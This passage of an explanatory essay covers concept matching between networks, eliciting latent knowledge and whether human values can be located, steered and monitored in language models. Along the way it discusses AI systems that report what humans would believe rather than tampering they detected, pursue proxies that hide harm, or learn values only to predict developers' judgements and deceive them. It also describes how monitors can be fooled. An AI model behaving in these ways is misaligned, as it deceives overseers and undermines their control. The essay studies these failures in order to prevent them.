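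This matters for translated steering vectors, which researchers often judge by whether they change the second model's output. The exclusivity score for crosscoder features also relies on steering. Sutter and colleagues suggest that probes and SAEs could have a similar problem, though they haven't tested this.

Model stitching can also make unrelated networks look compatible. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and even stitched clusters of random noise to image classifiers. This presumably works with noise because the stitching map can send each cluster to the activations for one class. The later layers then produce that class's label, although the noise contains no information about images.

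The result depends on how researchers train the map. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) says that maps trained on the final output may be too forgiving, because they can exploit irregularities in how the second network makes decisions. Maps trained to reproduce the second network's activations can be too strict, because they count differences as errors even when later layers ignore them. Chen and colleagues trained their maps in the stricter way, so the criticism about being too forgiving applies less to their stitched language models.

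### Eliciting latent knowledge

So far, A's answers have been the standard for a correct match, which is a problem when B is the better network. Suppose A mistakes 100 huskies for wolves in a set of 10,000 pictures, and B gets them all right. A matcher that reads B's dog concept disagrees with A on 100 pictures, so it appears to have a 1% error rate. A matcher that correctly predicts A's answers from B's activations appears to have no errors. The second does better by the commenter's criterion, but Wentworth had hoped that matching would use the better network's extra accuracy.

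Researchers could remove the huskies from the training set, but then both matchers would score perfectly and nothing would favour the one they want.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes the same problem with a person in A's place. ("Latent" knowledge is knowledge that a system has but doesn't report.) In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the series whose predicted picture looks best. In some of these futures, a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera, so the picture still looks fine. The system must have represented the tampering in some form to predict the picture correctly.

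The developers therefore train a reporter, which reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can only train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters do equally well on those:

- The direct translator finds what the system has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

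They differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when people most need the right answer. If the people who label the training data ever make mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the translator and find a possible failure for each. In one, a person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then supply the true answers. This would expose a reporter that copies the second person's beliefs, but not one that reasons with human concepts more thoroughly than either person. Such a reporter would still miss tampering that depends on physics no human understands.

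Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters. This should favour a translator, which only has to locate a few concepts, over a simulator, which needs a whole model of how people reason. But the simulator stays the same size as the system grows, while the translator may need more and more steps to get from the system's concepts to human ones, so the simulator could eventually become the simpler of the two. Penalising the reporter's computing time may run into the same difficulty, although Christiano and colleagues think a clever choice of training questions might overcome it.

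The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. A human simulator could get this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

A linear restriction is a strong form of the penalty on complexity, so it could fail in the same way. Representing what people believe helps a language model predict human writing, so the model probably does represent it, possibly along a simple direction. If the model's own estimate of what is true is harder to extract linearly, the best linear match for "true" might be "people would call this true".

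These are worst-case arguments, in which Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation where it fails, however unlikely. They also think it plausible that training on easy questions would produce a direct translator, since the system has already worked out the answer. But a developer can't tell which reporter training has produced by looking only at scores on cases people can check.

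### Comparing the checks

| Check | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen inputs | The matcher memorised its examples | A shortcut works on all the test inputs too |
| Search for disagreements | The matcher fails in rare cases | A and the matcher make the same mistake |
| Changing the matched feature | B's output doesn't depend on the feature | The map has connected two unrelated directions |
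| Removing the matched feature | B doesn't need the feature | B has a backup, so a real feature looks unused |
| A second method | The result comes from a quirk of the first method | Both methods rely on the same faulty labels |

The easiest check is to test the match on unseen inputs. This is more informative if they differ from the training inputs in a way that would make a likely shortcut fail. For the mango sentences, this meant using new names. For a dishonesty probe, it might mean using true and false statements in an unfamiliar format or another language.

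A deliberate search finds failures that random tests would take too long to reach. But if it finds none, there is no equivalent of the 3/n bound, because the search may have been weak. Someone also has to decide which answer is right in each disagreement. The most useful cases are those where A is wrong and people know the answer from another source, such as a photograph of a wolf-like husky whose owner has recorded the breed. If the matcher labels the photograph "dog", it is at least not copying A. This test needs such a source, so it can't cover a vault theft that nobody could ever discover.

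Interventions don't need labels from A, so they complement the first two checks well. Researchers can both change a feature and remove it, as Sutter and colleagues did for addition, and they can check several consequences of the change. Suppose a language model is writing a story about the vault. Changing whether the diamond is there should affect what the thief can later sell, while changing what the guard believes should mainly affect what the guard says. If changing the matched feature affects only what the guard says, the feature probably represents the guard's belief. But researchers have to know which consequences to expect, and they may not know this for a concept that humans barely understand.

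A second method helps more when its mistakes are independent of the first's. If two methods each accept 10% of wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of wrong matches will pass both, but if their mistakes come entirely from A's labels, 10% will. A probe and a translation map that both learn from A's answers may therefore agree because they share A's mistakes. An SAE trained on B alone is more independent because it uses no labels from A. However, someone still has to pick the matching feature from the SAE's list, and picking the one that agrees best with A brings A's mistakes back in.

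## Whether human values can be found and matched as a concept

A faithful match carries over any mistake in network A's concept. Mistakes in a concept of dogs are easy to notice, because people can look at a few hundred pictures and see where A goes wrong. With human values, someone first has to find a correct concept in some network, and much of the 2020 thread is an argument about how hard that would be.

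### Containing values without using them

The critic in the thread recalled an older argument for AI risk, that human values are too complicated for an intelligent system to arrive at by itself. GPT-3 seemed to undermine that argument, since a model that learns from so much human writing presumably learns a lot about what people want.

Wentworth agreed that a good predictor would contain human values. A system that simulated people's physics, for instance, would contain their values the same way their brains do, without any part that specifically represents values. He expected something similar of models like GPT-3, which might compute with lower-level components that together amount to human values without ever using "human values" as a single object.

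If this is right, better predictions won't make values easier to find, because someone still has to identify them inside the model. Wentworth concluded that supervised learning, which trains a system on labelled examples, can't solve this problem even in principle, because it only rewards accurate predictions of the labels.

The critic asked what makes pointing to human values fundamentally different from pointing to a dog, and suggested there might just be more things that resemble human values without being them. Wentworth said that human values are more abstract. "Human" is about as abstract as "dog", but "human values" also requires a notion of people wanting things, which is a different kind of model from one that recognises animals. The critic replied that recognising a dog also takes several levels of abstraction, from the edges of objects and the texture of fur to legs and ears, and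 that networks learn those easily.

### The koala and the label "koala"

The critic argued that abstract concepts aren't so hard to locate, and gave the example of a network trained on many animals but no marsupials. The network has no concept of a koala, but it has the components to build one, and after some further training on marsupials it can recognise koalas. This is ordinary transfer learning, in which a network reuses what it learned on one task for another. The critic thought locating human values might be trickier, but only in degree.

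Wentworth generally agreed about the degree and said his worry applied to koalas too. A network can sort marsupials correctly without using the concept of a koala, for example by modeling the physical process that produces the label "koala".

Suppose volunteers label 1,000 photographs. They miss five koalas hidden behind leaves and label three soft toys as koalas. A network that detects koalas perfectly disagrees with eight labels and scores 99.2% accuracy, while a network that predicts the volunteers' labels scores 100%, so training favours the second network.

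Eight mistakes hardly matter in a photo collection, but suppose a system learns to predict how people rate outcomes. The ratings go up when people's lives improve, and also when nobody tells them the bad news. The ratings are a proxy for what people value, meaning that they usually track it but can diverge from it. If the system then looks for plans with high predicted ratings, some of the best-scoring plans may be the ones that hide the most harm. Wentworth called this a Goodhart problem, after the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim for it. The human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge* similarly reports what a person would believe about the diamond instead of what is true.

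The critic proposed two remedies. One was active learning, in which the system looks for cases where its candidate concepts disagree, and people label those cases. This would correct the soft toy labels, since a volunteer who sees a close-up will recognize the mistake. It works less well when people would still be wrong after a closer look. The new labels also come from the same process as the old ones, so a network that predicts what volunteers say after a closer look fits them just as well as one that detects koalas.

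The other remedy was to act only where all the candidate notions of human values agree. The critic also suggested training a diverse range of models that all fit the data, which would supply the candidates. This seems to me the best of the replies, because a bad plan is blocked if even one candidate correctly rejects it, and nobody has to know which candidate is right.

However, requiring every candidate to approve a plan rules out many good plans. If ten candidates each approve 90% of good plans, and their mistakes are unrelated, all ten approve only 35% of them. A less obvious difficulty is deciding which candidates "fit the data". In the koala example, the correct concept disagrees with eight labels, so a rule that keeps only candidates with perfect scores would exclude it. Someone has to decide how many disagreements to tolerate. Wentworth similarly said that a concept made of several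 models still has to specify which models.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth returned to this difficulty in an essay later in 2020 and called it the pointers problem. He argued that people's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world, not directly on what they observe or on the physical state of the world.

For example, a mother wants her son, who lives abroad, to be happy, not just to send cheerful messages. She never observes his happiness, but she uses it to help explain the messages she gets. To help her, an AI system would have to find whatever corresponds to "happy" in its own model of the son. If that model is more detailed than hers, it might contain several candidates, such as his mood today or his satisfaction with his life, and she may never have had to choose between them. A model might also contain no match for what someone values. Someone may want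 the ghosts of their ancestors to be at peace, and an accurate model of the world presumably has no variable for that.

Finding human values in a network is concept matching with a person in place of network A. It is harder in at least one respect, because nobody can record a person's thoughts as completely as a network's activations. Wentworth's later theory of natural latents gives conditions under which a person's concept has a counterpart in the network, but nobody has shown that the things people care about meet those conditions.

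The critic thought text might provide the pointer, because a network trained on moral philosophy should have some notion of what "human values" means. Another participant doubted this, because people write about the subject in confused and inconsistent ways, and the network need not connect the phrase with any one concept. The critic then suggested asking what a particular moral philosopher, or a committee of famous ones, would endorse. Wentworth replied that the committee's verdict is still a proxy, and that a system trained to predict it would learn the proxy.

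The critic answered that the same is true of any benevolent person's moral judgements, even if someone could copy that person's mind faithfully into a computer, and that Wentworth was rejecting a good solution because it wasn't perfect. Wentworth replied that he wouldn't give even such a person the power to launch nuclear weapons without a second key and other safeguards, and that powerful AI would be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

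By this point they were applying different standards. A committee's verdict could be a good guide for a system that people supervise and can switch off, but a bad one for a system whose decisions nobody can reverse. The critic also mentioned a smaller target, corrigibility, which means roughly that a system lets people correct it. If that worked, nobody would need a complete concept of human values in advance. They would still need to find the concept of accepting correction, but this looks more manageable. Huang and colleagues have already moved a steering vector for corrigibility between small models, though the earlier reservations about their method apply here too.

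### Inferring values from behaviour

People's actions also reveal what they value, and a system can learn from them without labels. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches someone act and infers the rewards that would best explain their actions, where a reward is a number for how much the person wants an outcome. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that the observer will get the values wrong unless it also works out which concepts the person is using.

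In their example, Alice wants coffee and would much rather go to a small bakery than to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that is unlocked. Alice doesn't know this, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows this concludes that she prefers fast food.

The standard method uses Bayes' rule:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

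Here ζ is the path Alice takes and R is the reward. To calculate how likely the path is, the observer assumes that she plans with an accurate map, T. Rane and colleagues infer the reward together with T̃, the map as Alice understands it:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Suppose the observer watches her in three neighbourhoods. In one, she can reach a bakery from the street, and she goes there. In the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that when both places seem open to her, she picks the one she likes less 5% of the time.

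| Alice prefers | Knows about unlocked buildings | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| the bakery | yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
| the bakery | no | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| fast food | yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
| fast food | no | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

The standard observer compares only the two "yes" rows and is 95% sure that Alice prefers fast food. An observer who starts by treating all four rows as equally likely is 91% sure that she prefers the bakery.

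Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes, where some walkers didn't notice gaps in the obstacles. In the hardest case, the walker reached its preferred goal in only one maze out of three. The joint model correctly inferred which goal the walker preferred, while the standard model assigned high confidence to the wrong one.

They then showed the paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In the hardest case, 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and at 0.76 with the standard model's, but these correlations rest on only four cases. The instructions told participants that walkers always go to their preferred goal if they think they can reach it, and that some might not notice the gaps. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this information, but not that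 they would have thought of it themselves.

A mathematical result gives a limit on how much worse the standard observer can do when it acts on what it has inferred:

difference ≤ (γ · R_max / (1 − γ)²) · (largest difference between T and T̃)

R_max is the size of the largest reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the limit by 110. A small misunderstanding about what someone knows could therefore lead to a large loss when the consequences go on for a long time, although the actual loss may be well below the limit.

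"Shared concepts" here means only that the observer knows which concepts Alice is using. It can keep its own accurate map instead of adopting hers, and tell her about the unlocked building. This is one reason to build a system that keeps abstract models alongside its most detailed one, as the critic suggested.

But the observers in the simulations had only two possible versions of T̃ to consider, both of which the researchers had written by hand. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a real situation has countless features that a person might or might not notice. Moral cases add a further difficulty. Someone who buys eggs from hens in small cages may not know how the hens live, or may know and not mind, and the purchases are the same either way.

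### Moral foundations in language models

Other researchers look for values directly in a network's activations. In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these five concerns in 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Seven were base models, and the other seven were the same models after training to follow instructions.

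The researchers used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each concern, such as a teenager laughing at someone struggling with their groceries. A language model generated most of them, and experts checked them. The researchers then made a steering vector for each concern by contrasting its scenarios with others, such as ones that only broke social conventions.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the resulting vectors agree with human judgement by applying them to Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven base models, and for all five concerns, the labelled posts tended to score higher along the vector for their concern than the comparison texts did. The tendency was sometimes slight. At the best layer for each concern, the paper's lower limit is that a labelled post outscores a comparison text more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

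Next, they steered each model along each vector while it answered a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of the 70 model-concern pairs, the answers moved in the expected direction and nearly in proportion to the strength of the steering. But the researchers tried every layer and chose the one with the strongest effect on the same questionnaire, so a high success rate isn't very surprising.

In a second, more demanding test, the models were steered from authority towards care, with the layer kept fixed, and given different questions, about general values and political views. Psychological research predicts the direction of change for seven scores. For example, concern for the welfare of all people should rise and attachment to tradition should fall.

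| Predictions that came true | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 4 |
| 6 of 7 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 |
| 3 or fewer | 4 |

Altogether, 68 of 98 predictions were correct, where chance would give about half. Some of the seven scores are partly averages of others, so there are fewer than 98 independent tests. The vectors seem to capture something beyond the first questionnaire in most of the models, but not reliably in all of them.

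It is less clear what the vectors capture. The researchers found the SAE features whose directions were closest to each vector and had a language model describe them, and people checked the results. Several of the features closest to the care vector respond to descriptions of atrocities and suffering, as one would hope. One feature close to the authority vector responds to polite, expert-sounding answers, including advice about clutter, and one close to the fairness vector responds to the quality of evidence in medical studies. "Authoritative" and "fair" can describe these texts, but assessing evidence carefully doesn't necessarily involve treating people fairly.

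Yu and colleagues regard the five separate directions as support for theories that morality has several distinct parts, and as evidence against the view that all of morality is ultimately about harm. I'm not sure the experiment can show this, because it started with texts already sorted into five groups based on one of these theories. Texts about five different sports would probably also give five separate directions, whether or not sport has five distinct parts.

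Further training also changed the directions. Training the models to follow instructions made care stand out more clearly from the comparison texts in the 8-billion-weight Llama model, but made all five concerns stand out less in the smallest Qwen model. A direction validated in a base model may therefore need to be checked again after further training.

### How "security" became "digital security"

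Another theory from psychology, by Shalom Schwartz, lists ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, searched for all ten in language models and found a clear case of a proxy.

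GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was first asked to write some texts that express the value of security and some that don't. Many of the security texts were about digital or financial matters, which hardly came up in the others. Of the 25 most frequent words in each group, 22 were not on the other group's list. A classifier trained on these texts can do well by recognising the topic, so it partly learns "digital security" instead of security as a value.

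To correct this, Jin and colleagues asked for a counterpart to every positive text, with the same setting and sentence structure but the opposite value. The number of frequent words found in only one group fell from 22 to 8, and those left in the positive group were words like "safe" and "secure". They then listed the words that the security vector promotes most strongly in Llama 3 8B. "Security" and "diligence" are on the list, but the first word is "Installing", which may be left over from the digital topic or related to locks and alarms.

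The mistake matters because the classifier also controls the steering. Its estimate that the activations h express the value is σ(w·h + b), as for any linear probe. Jin and colleagues move the activations along w just far enough for this estimate to reach a chosen level P₀:

distance = ( log(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − w·h − b ) / ‖w‖

If the classifier had learned the concept of digital security, the steering could stop as soon as the activations resembled those for a text about passwords, and this would count as success under the method's own measure.

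With the corrected texts, three people judged that the method made Llama 2 7B give priority to the intended value in 79% to 87% of its answers, compared with 30% to 43% when the researchers only instructed the model to have that value. Steering on every question lowered the model's average score on four unrelated subjects from 0.476 to 0.272. A filter that turned off steering for such questions raised the score to 0.455.

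### Values with and without instructions

A language model may express benevolence because of its training, or because a user tells it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested whether the same internal directions are responsible in both cases. They collected about 26,000 real user questions and had models answer them, once with no mention of values and once with an instruction to prioritise a particular value. For each condition, they made a vector by contrasting the answers that a language model judged to express the value with those it judged not to.

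This gave the researchers two vectors for each of Schwartz's values, which they call intrinsic and prompted. The two pointed in partly similar directions, so the researchers tested what was distinct in each by removing the part that lay along the other. The table shows how much each version raised the intended value in Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the ten values and five languages.

| Vector | Multiple-choice answers (6-point scale) | Free answers (10-point scale) |
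|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Without the overlap, the prompted vector kept most of its effect on multiple-choice questions, while the intrinsic vector lost most of its effect. In free answers, each lost about half, so the difference between the two vectors depends a lot on the answer format.

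Neurons that contributed only to the intrinsic vector for achievement responded to personal projects, effort and setbacks, even where the text didn't mention achievement. Those that contributed only to a prompted vector tended to respond to obvious keywords, such as "threat" for security. When Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each value, the ten differences resembled one another. They appear to contain a general tendency to follow instructions, unrelated to any particular value.

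Matching "benevolence" between two networks is complicated because the first network has at least two candidate vectors for it. A researcher who translates the prompted vector may carry over some obedience along with the benevolence. The vector would still pass a test that only measures whether the second network's answers become more benevolent.

The part that the two vectors share looks more promising. Han and colleagues found that the shared directions for the ten values roughly reproduce Schwartz's circle, more clearly for its four broad groups than for the individual values. The separate parts didn't reproduce it. In Llama 2, Jin and colleagues found that related values had similar vectors, but so did some conflicting ones, such as security and self-direction. Even a model that reproduced the whole circle would only have learned how human values relate to each other, which it could do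 by reading about people whose values it doesn't share.

### Has anyone matched a value between networks?

None of these three studies matched a value between networks. Yu and colleagues built a care vector separately in each of 14 models, using the same scenarios, but didn't test whether a translation map turns one model's vector into another's. Han and colleagues showed that vectors built from English text also work in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean within the same model.

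The closest studies have narrower targets than human values. Huang and colleagues moved a vector for harmfulness between language models, Poppi and colleagues moved a safety direction to image generators, and Jiralerspong and Bricken moved an "evil" persona that took a different form in the second model. Broader concepts can be misidentified. In the shared dictionary in *SharedSAE*, the best candidate for moral wrongdoing turned out to be a feature for negative language in general.

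The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run with existing tools. Researchers could fit a translation map between two models on text unrelated to morality, translate the care vector, and compare its effects with those of the second model's own care vector. They should also check that the translated vector raises care more than it raises loyalty or obedience. A good result would show that the two models have matching concepts of care as the scenarios define it, but not whether the scenarios define it correctly.

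### Whose values

Even "fairness" can mean different things to different people. Suppose two people share £800 for a job on which one worked 10 hours and the other 30. Equal shares give each £400, while shares proportional to hours give £200 and £600. The two may disagree about which split is fair, even if both sincerely want a fair one. A recent version of Moral Foundations Theory therefore divides fairness into equality and proportionality, but Yu and colleagues averaged the two into a single score. A vector that raises this average could be raising either one, and a faithful match in another network would have the same ambiguity.

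In the thread, Wentworth thought this kind of problem was manageable for "tasty ice cream flavors", which is a natural category as long as we know who is speaking. A system can serve each customer their own favourite. The £800 is different because there is only one payment to divide, and knowing exactly what each person thinks is fair doesn't settle how to divide it.

Agreement among many networks is weak evidence that a value is right. If ten models from different companies had matching concepts of fairness, the match could simply reflect their training data, because the models were trained on much of the same text. Networks trained on the writings of a society in which nearly every author accepted slavery would probably agree with each other too, and their agreement would be no evidence that slavery was acceptable.

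The text used to train models also represents humanity unevenly. Yu and colleagues note that training on mostly English text can tilt models towards the values of Western, educated and wealthy societies, and that this tilt may persist when the models work in other languages. Their scenarios and Reddit posts were in English, and most of the 39 people who compared the generated scenarios with the original ones were doctoral students in computer science or psychology. Networks trained on different text can have visibly different values, as with the opposed political features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Qwen and Llama.

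Han and colleagues suggest that developers could use value directions to adapt one model to people with different values and cultures, without retraining it. That would suit many everyday uses, such as advice on how to spend a holiday. But if the two workers each ask their own version of the model how to divide the £800, one version could recommend equal shares and the other shares based on hours worked. The workers would still have to agree on a division.

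## Whether a network that has the concept will act on it

Suppose people settle disagreements like the one over the £800, and researchers correctly match the resulting concept of human values in a much more capable network. The researchers would then know how the network represents what people value, but not whether it uses that representation to choose its actions. A language model also represents spelling mistakes and flat-earthers' opinions, because both help it predict text.

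### Understanding without pursuing

The older argument for AI risk allowed for a system that understands people well. Suppose a few mislabelled examples in training leave a factory's AI system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system may know that its developers wanted something else. But it compares plans by its own goal, and the plans its developers would prefer lead to fewer paperclips. Its understanding of people may make it more dangerous, because it can predict which plans they would try to stop.

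Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, think people often misread the argument that AI is hard to align. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), they write that they too expect it to be easy to get GPT-3 to give the approved answers to simple ethical word problems, and that they never thought this was the hard part.

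Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, asked whether GPT-4 should change this view, since it followed directions and kept within moral constraints fairly well. He argues that people can now ask a model which outcomes are good and get answers nearly as reliable as an average person's. This gives developers something close to a usable measure of value, which he thinks the older argument treated as hard to get. He doesn't claim that the institute expected AI systems to misunderstand human values. Critics replied that even a usable measure doesn't make a system pursue good outcomes. Some of the disagreement seems to have been about words, because Barnett meant roughly the values people report when asked, while his critics meant what people would endorse after much more knowledge and reflection.

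A model that has only learned to predict text can't show whether a network with a concept of human values will act on it, because the model doesn't yet pursue outcomes in the world. Further training, or software built around the model, may turn it into an agent that does. Whether the concept of values guides the agent depends on that step.

There is some evidence that today's models can have a concept without using it. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues, who found that language models' judgements of concrete cases can conflict with the abstract principles they endorse. The steering experiments by Jin and colleagues point the same way, because moving Llama 2's activations along a value's direction worked much better than telling it to hold that value. This suggests the model had a usable representation of the value that a plain instruction often failed to engage. Neither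 result shows that a model has a hidden goal of its own.

### How training might connect the two

Wentworth described a more hopeful possibility, which he called alignment by default, in another 2020 essay that grew out of the same exchange. A network first learns to predict a large amount of data and, if all goes well, forms a simple internal representation of human values. Developers then train it on examples of what people want. These examples are only a proxy for human values, like the koala labels, but they might lead the network to use the concept it already has.

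The koala labels show why this might work. The volunteers made eight mistakes in 1,000 photographs. If developers train on only 50 of them, chosen at random, there is about a two-thirds chance that the sample contains no mistakes. A network that already has a concept of a koala can then get every label right by using it. Learning the volunteers' habits would take extra work and wouldn't improve the score. Those habits become worth learning if the developers train on all 1,000 photographs, because the mistakes are then included.

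Wentworth's path therefore needs data good enough to single out human values but too poor to reveal how people produced the labels. He admitted that such data may not exist.

He thought there was about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would form a simple representation of human values. If they did, he gave this kind of training a 10% to 20% chance of success. Overall, he put the chance of success at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He later became more confident that the things people care about have simple representations, but remained less sure about human values themselves.

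His main worry was deception in a broad sense, including deception that no system plans. If developers try many training methods and keep the systems that seem to do what people want, they favour systems that look right, whether or not they are.

One critic doubted that the network would settle on the right concept even with suitable data. A good predictor of human writing probably has a separate concept for what each of several groups says about values. If the labels come from what people say, one of these concepts is likely to fit the labels better than the concept of human values does.

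Wentworth also argued that if most predictive systems learn the concept of human values correctly, a system is less likely to pursue a rough approximation of those values. A commenter replied that this doesn't rule out deception, because the system could learn the correct concept and use it only to predict how its developers will judge it.

If alignment by default worked, the system would pursue a basically correct concept of human values. It could then help design its successors without a small error growing at each step. But nobody could be sure that it had worked. Wentworth suggested that if researchers could identify the concept in one model, they would want a way to translate it into new systems. People hope concept matching will provide one.

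### Reading the concept with a monitor

Developers could also use a matched concept themselves instead of hoping that training gets the network to act on it. The least ambitious way is to build a monitor that reads the concept from the network's activations and alerts someone when the reading indicates a problem.

A monitor can work even if the concept doesn't guide what the network does. It is most useful when a network represents a problem but doesn't change its behaviour, for example when it represents a message as misleading and still sends it. But the network has to represent the problem while it is acting, in a form and place the monitor can read, and someone has to respond to the monitor's warnings.

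The choice of layer can matter a great deal. When Yu and colleagues tested their moral vectors on Reddit posts, the typical labelled post scored lower than texts about ordinary social conventions in 33% of the layers of the base 8-billion-weight Llama model, when it should have scored higher. In the version trained to follow instructions, this happened in only 4% of layers. A monitor in one of the reversed layers would tend to give lower readings when moral content was present than when it was absent.

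Some newer tools use a trained model to describe another model's activations in words. This makes the readings easier to understand, but the descriptions may be made up. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that nobody can trace which part of the activations produced which part of the explanation. A tool might report that a model was reasoning about being evaluated when its activations contain no such reasoning. An operator who relies on invented descriptions could waste time on a false warning or, if falsely reassured, leave a dangerous system running.

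Even a fairly inaccurate monitor can be useful. Suppose one message in 10,000 is dishonest, and the monitor flags 90% of dishonest messages and 1% of honest ones. Out of a million messages, it flags about 10,100, including 90 of the 100 dishonest ones. More than 99% of the flagged messages are honest, but reviewers can find most of the dishonest ones by reading about 1% of the total.

### Pushing behaviour with a steering vector

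Steering works only if the network's later layers respond to the direction in the right way, so it isn't enough for the activations to contain the concept.

A common method adds the steering vector at the same strength every time. Jin and colleagues tried this on Llama 2, and three people judged the results. The model gave priority to the intended value in only 47% to 52% of its answers, and about 86% of the answers were fluent. One answer contained the garbled phrase "traditional holays". Jin and colleagues' method, which moves the activations only as far as its classifier requires, did much better on both measures, with at least 99% of answers fluent. It also does not steer the last five layers, because steering them tended to make the text less fluent. Jin and colleagues suspect that those layers mostly arrange the words. Fluent answers can still be wrong, and the model scored lower on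 unrelated subjects when the filter was off.

In another test, the researchers told the model to play a person who violates a value, then steered it towards that value. The steering worked about as well as it did without that instruction. This would be a useful defence against a malicious user, but if the steering vector were wrong, an ordinary user might not be able to correct the model by telling it about the error.

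The method worked less well for some values, such as power, and it handles only one value at a time. Jin and colleagues report that existing methods for combining values may not work well, judging by their first attempts. This is a serious limit, because most hard decisions involve several values. A family deciding whether an elderly parent should live alone has to weigh safety against independence, and strengthening both concepts doesn't determine how much of one to give up for the other.

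Steering strength also has to be readjusted after further training. The table shows how instruction training changed the effect of steering on answers to the moral questionnaire in Yu and colleagues' experiments, at the same steering strength relative to the size of the activations.

| Models | Effect after instruction training, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | about 20 times as large |
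| Llama 3.1 8B | about 3.5 times as large |
| Four Qwen models | about a quarter to a half as large |

A steering strength that was mild for the base version of Mistral could be far too strong for the trained version. General abilities held up as long as the steering was no more than about 20% of the size of the activations. Yu and colleagues also steered with the ten SAE features closest to each moral vector. In 17 of 20 cases, these features changed the answers more than the moral vector did, so an intervention can be more interpretable without being weaker.

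A model's answers to a questionnaire may differ from what it does. A model that gives compassion a higher rating may still harm someone during a task with hundreds of steps. If some other part of the network chooses the plan, steering towards kindness might only make the model describe the same plan in kinder words.

### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposed a method called retargeting the search. Researchers would find the concept they want the system to pursue and the part of the system that searches for plans, then rewire that part so that the concept becomes its target. Similarly, a driver can enter a new destination into a satellite navigation system, and the same program finds a route to it.

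The proposal assumes that the system has an internal concept for the intended target and has developed a general-purpose search that can work towards many different targets. If both assumptions hold, people can set the system's goal directly, so they don't have to worry that training has given it a different goal from the one they intended, though they still have to choose the right one.

Wentworth thinks researchers would probably have to express the target as a combination of the system's concepts, rather than find a single concept that matches it. They might also need to reset the target repeatedly during training, before a badly aimed search becomes powerful. He guesses that "what the user intends" is easier to express as such a combination than "human values".

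It isn't clear that capable systems will contain such a search. One critic in the comments considered this assumption a very specific guess about how intelligence works. A system can't examine every possible plan, so it may generate ten and pick the best. Most of the planning then happens when it generates those ten, and changing how it ranks them may not help if they were all aimed at the old goal.

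Another commenter made a similar point with Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible moves. Its search could in principle serve other goals, such as keeping as many pawns as possible. But its rules of thumb and its table of solved endgames are designed for winning, so with a new goal it would have to search without most of their help.

Wentworth answered that a system can work out new rules of thumb by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide for the real search. The same method works for any destination in the maze. He also pointed to people, such as an organiser who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad before Christmas and settle neighbours' complaints about a party. The same person could work towards each of these goals,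 so something in the brain seems to be retargetable.

The critic doubted that we could easily retarget an adult's search, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought we basically could, but that the result would be quite unlike a normal person because it would pursue one aim single-mindedly, while people spend much of their time acting on habit. People also set themselves smaller goals as they go, so Wentworth would replace only the outermost goal and let the search keep finding the steps towards it. The critic accepted that such a system could be built but still expected real ones to rely more on skills specialised for their training.

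The evidence so far comes mostly from small or narrow systems. In 2023, researchers described how to control a maze-solving network, and in 2024, others reported that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead. These results fall far short of finding a general search process in a language model and directing it at a concept such as care.

The system's own goal may also be particularly hard to find. Researchers can find the concept of a dog by showing the network pictures of dogs. The same method won't identify the system's goal, because a text about a goal activates the concept of that goal whether or not the system pursues it.

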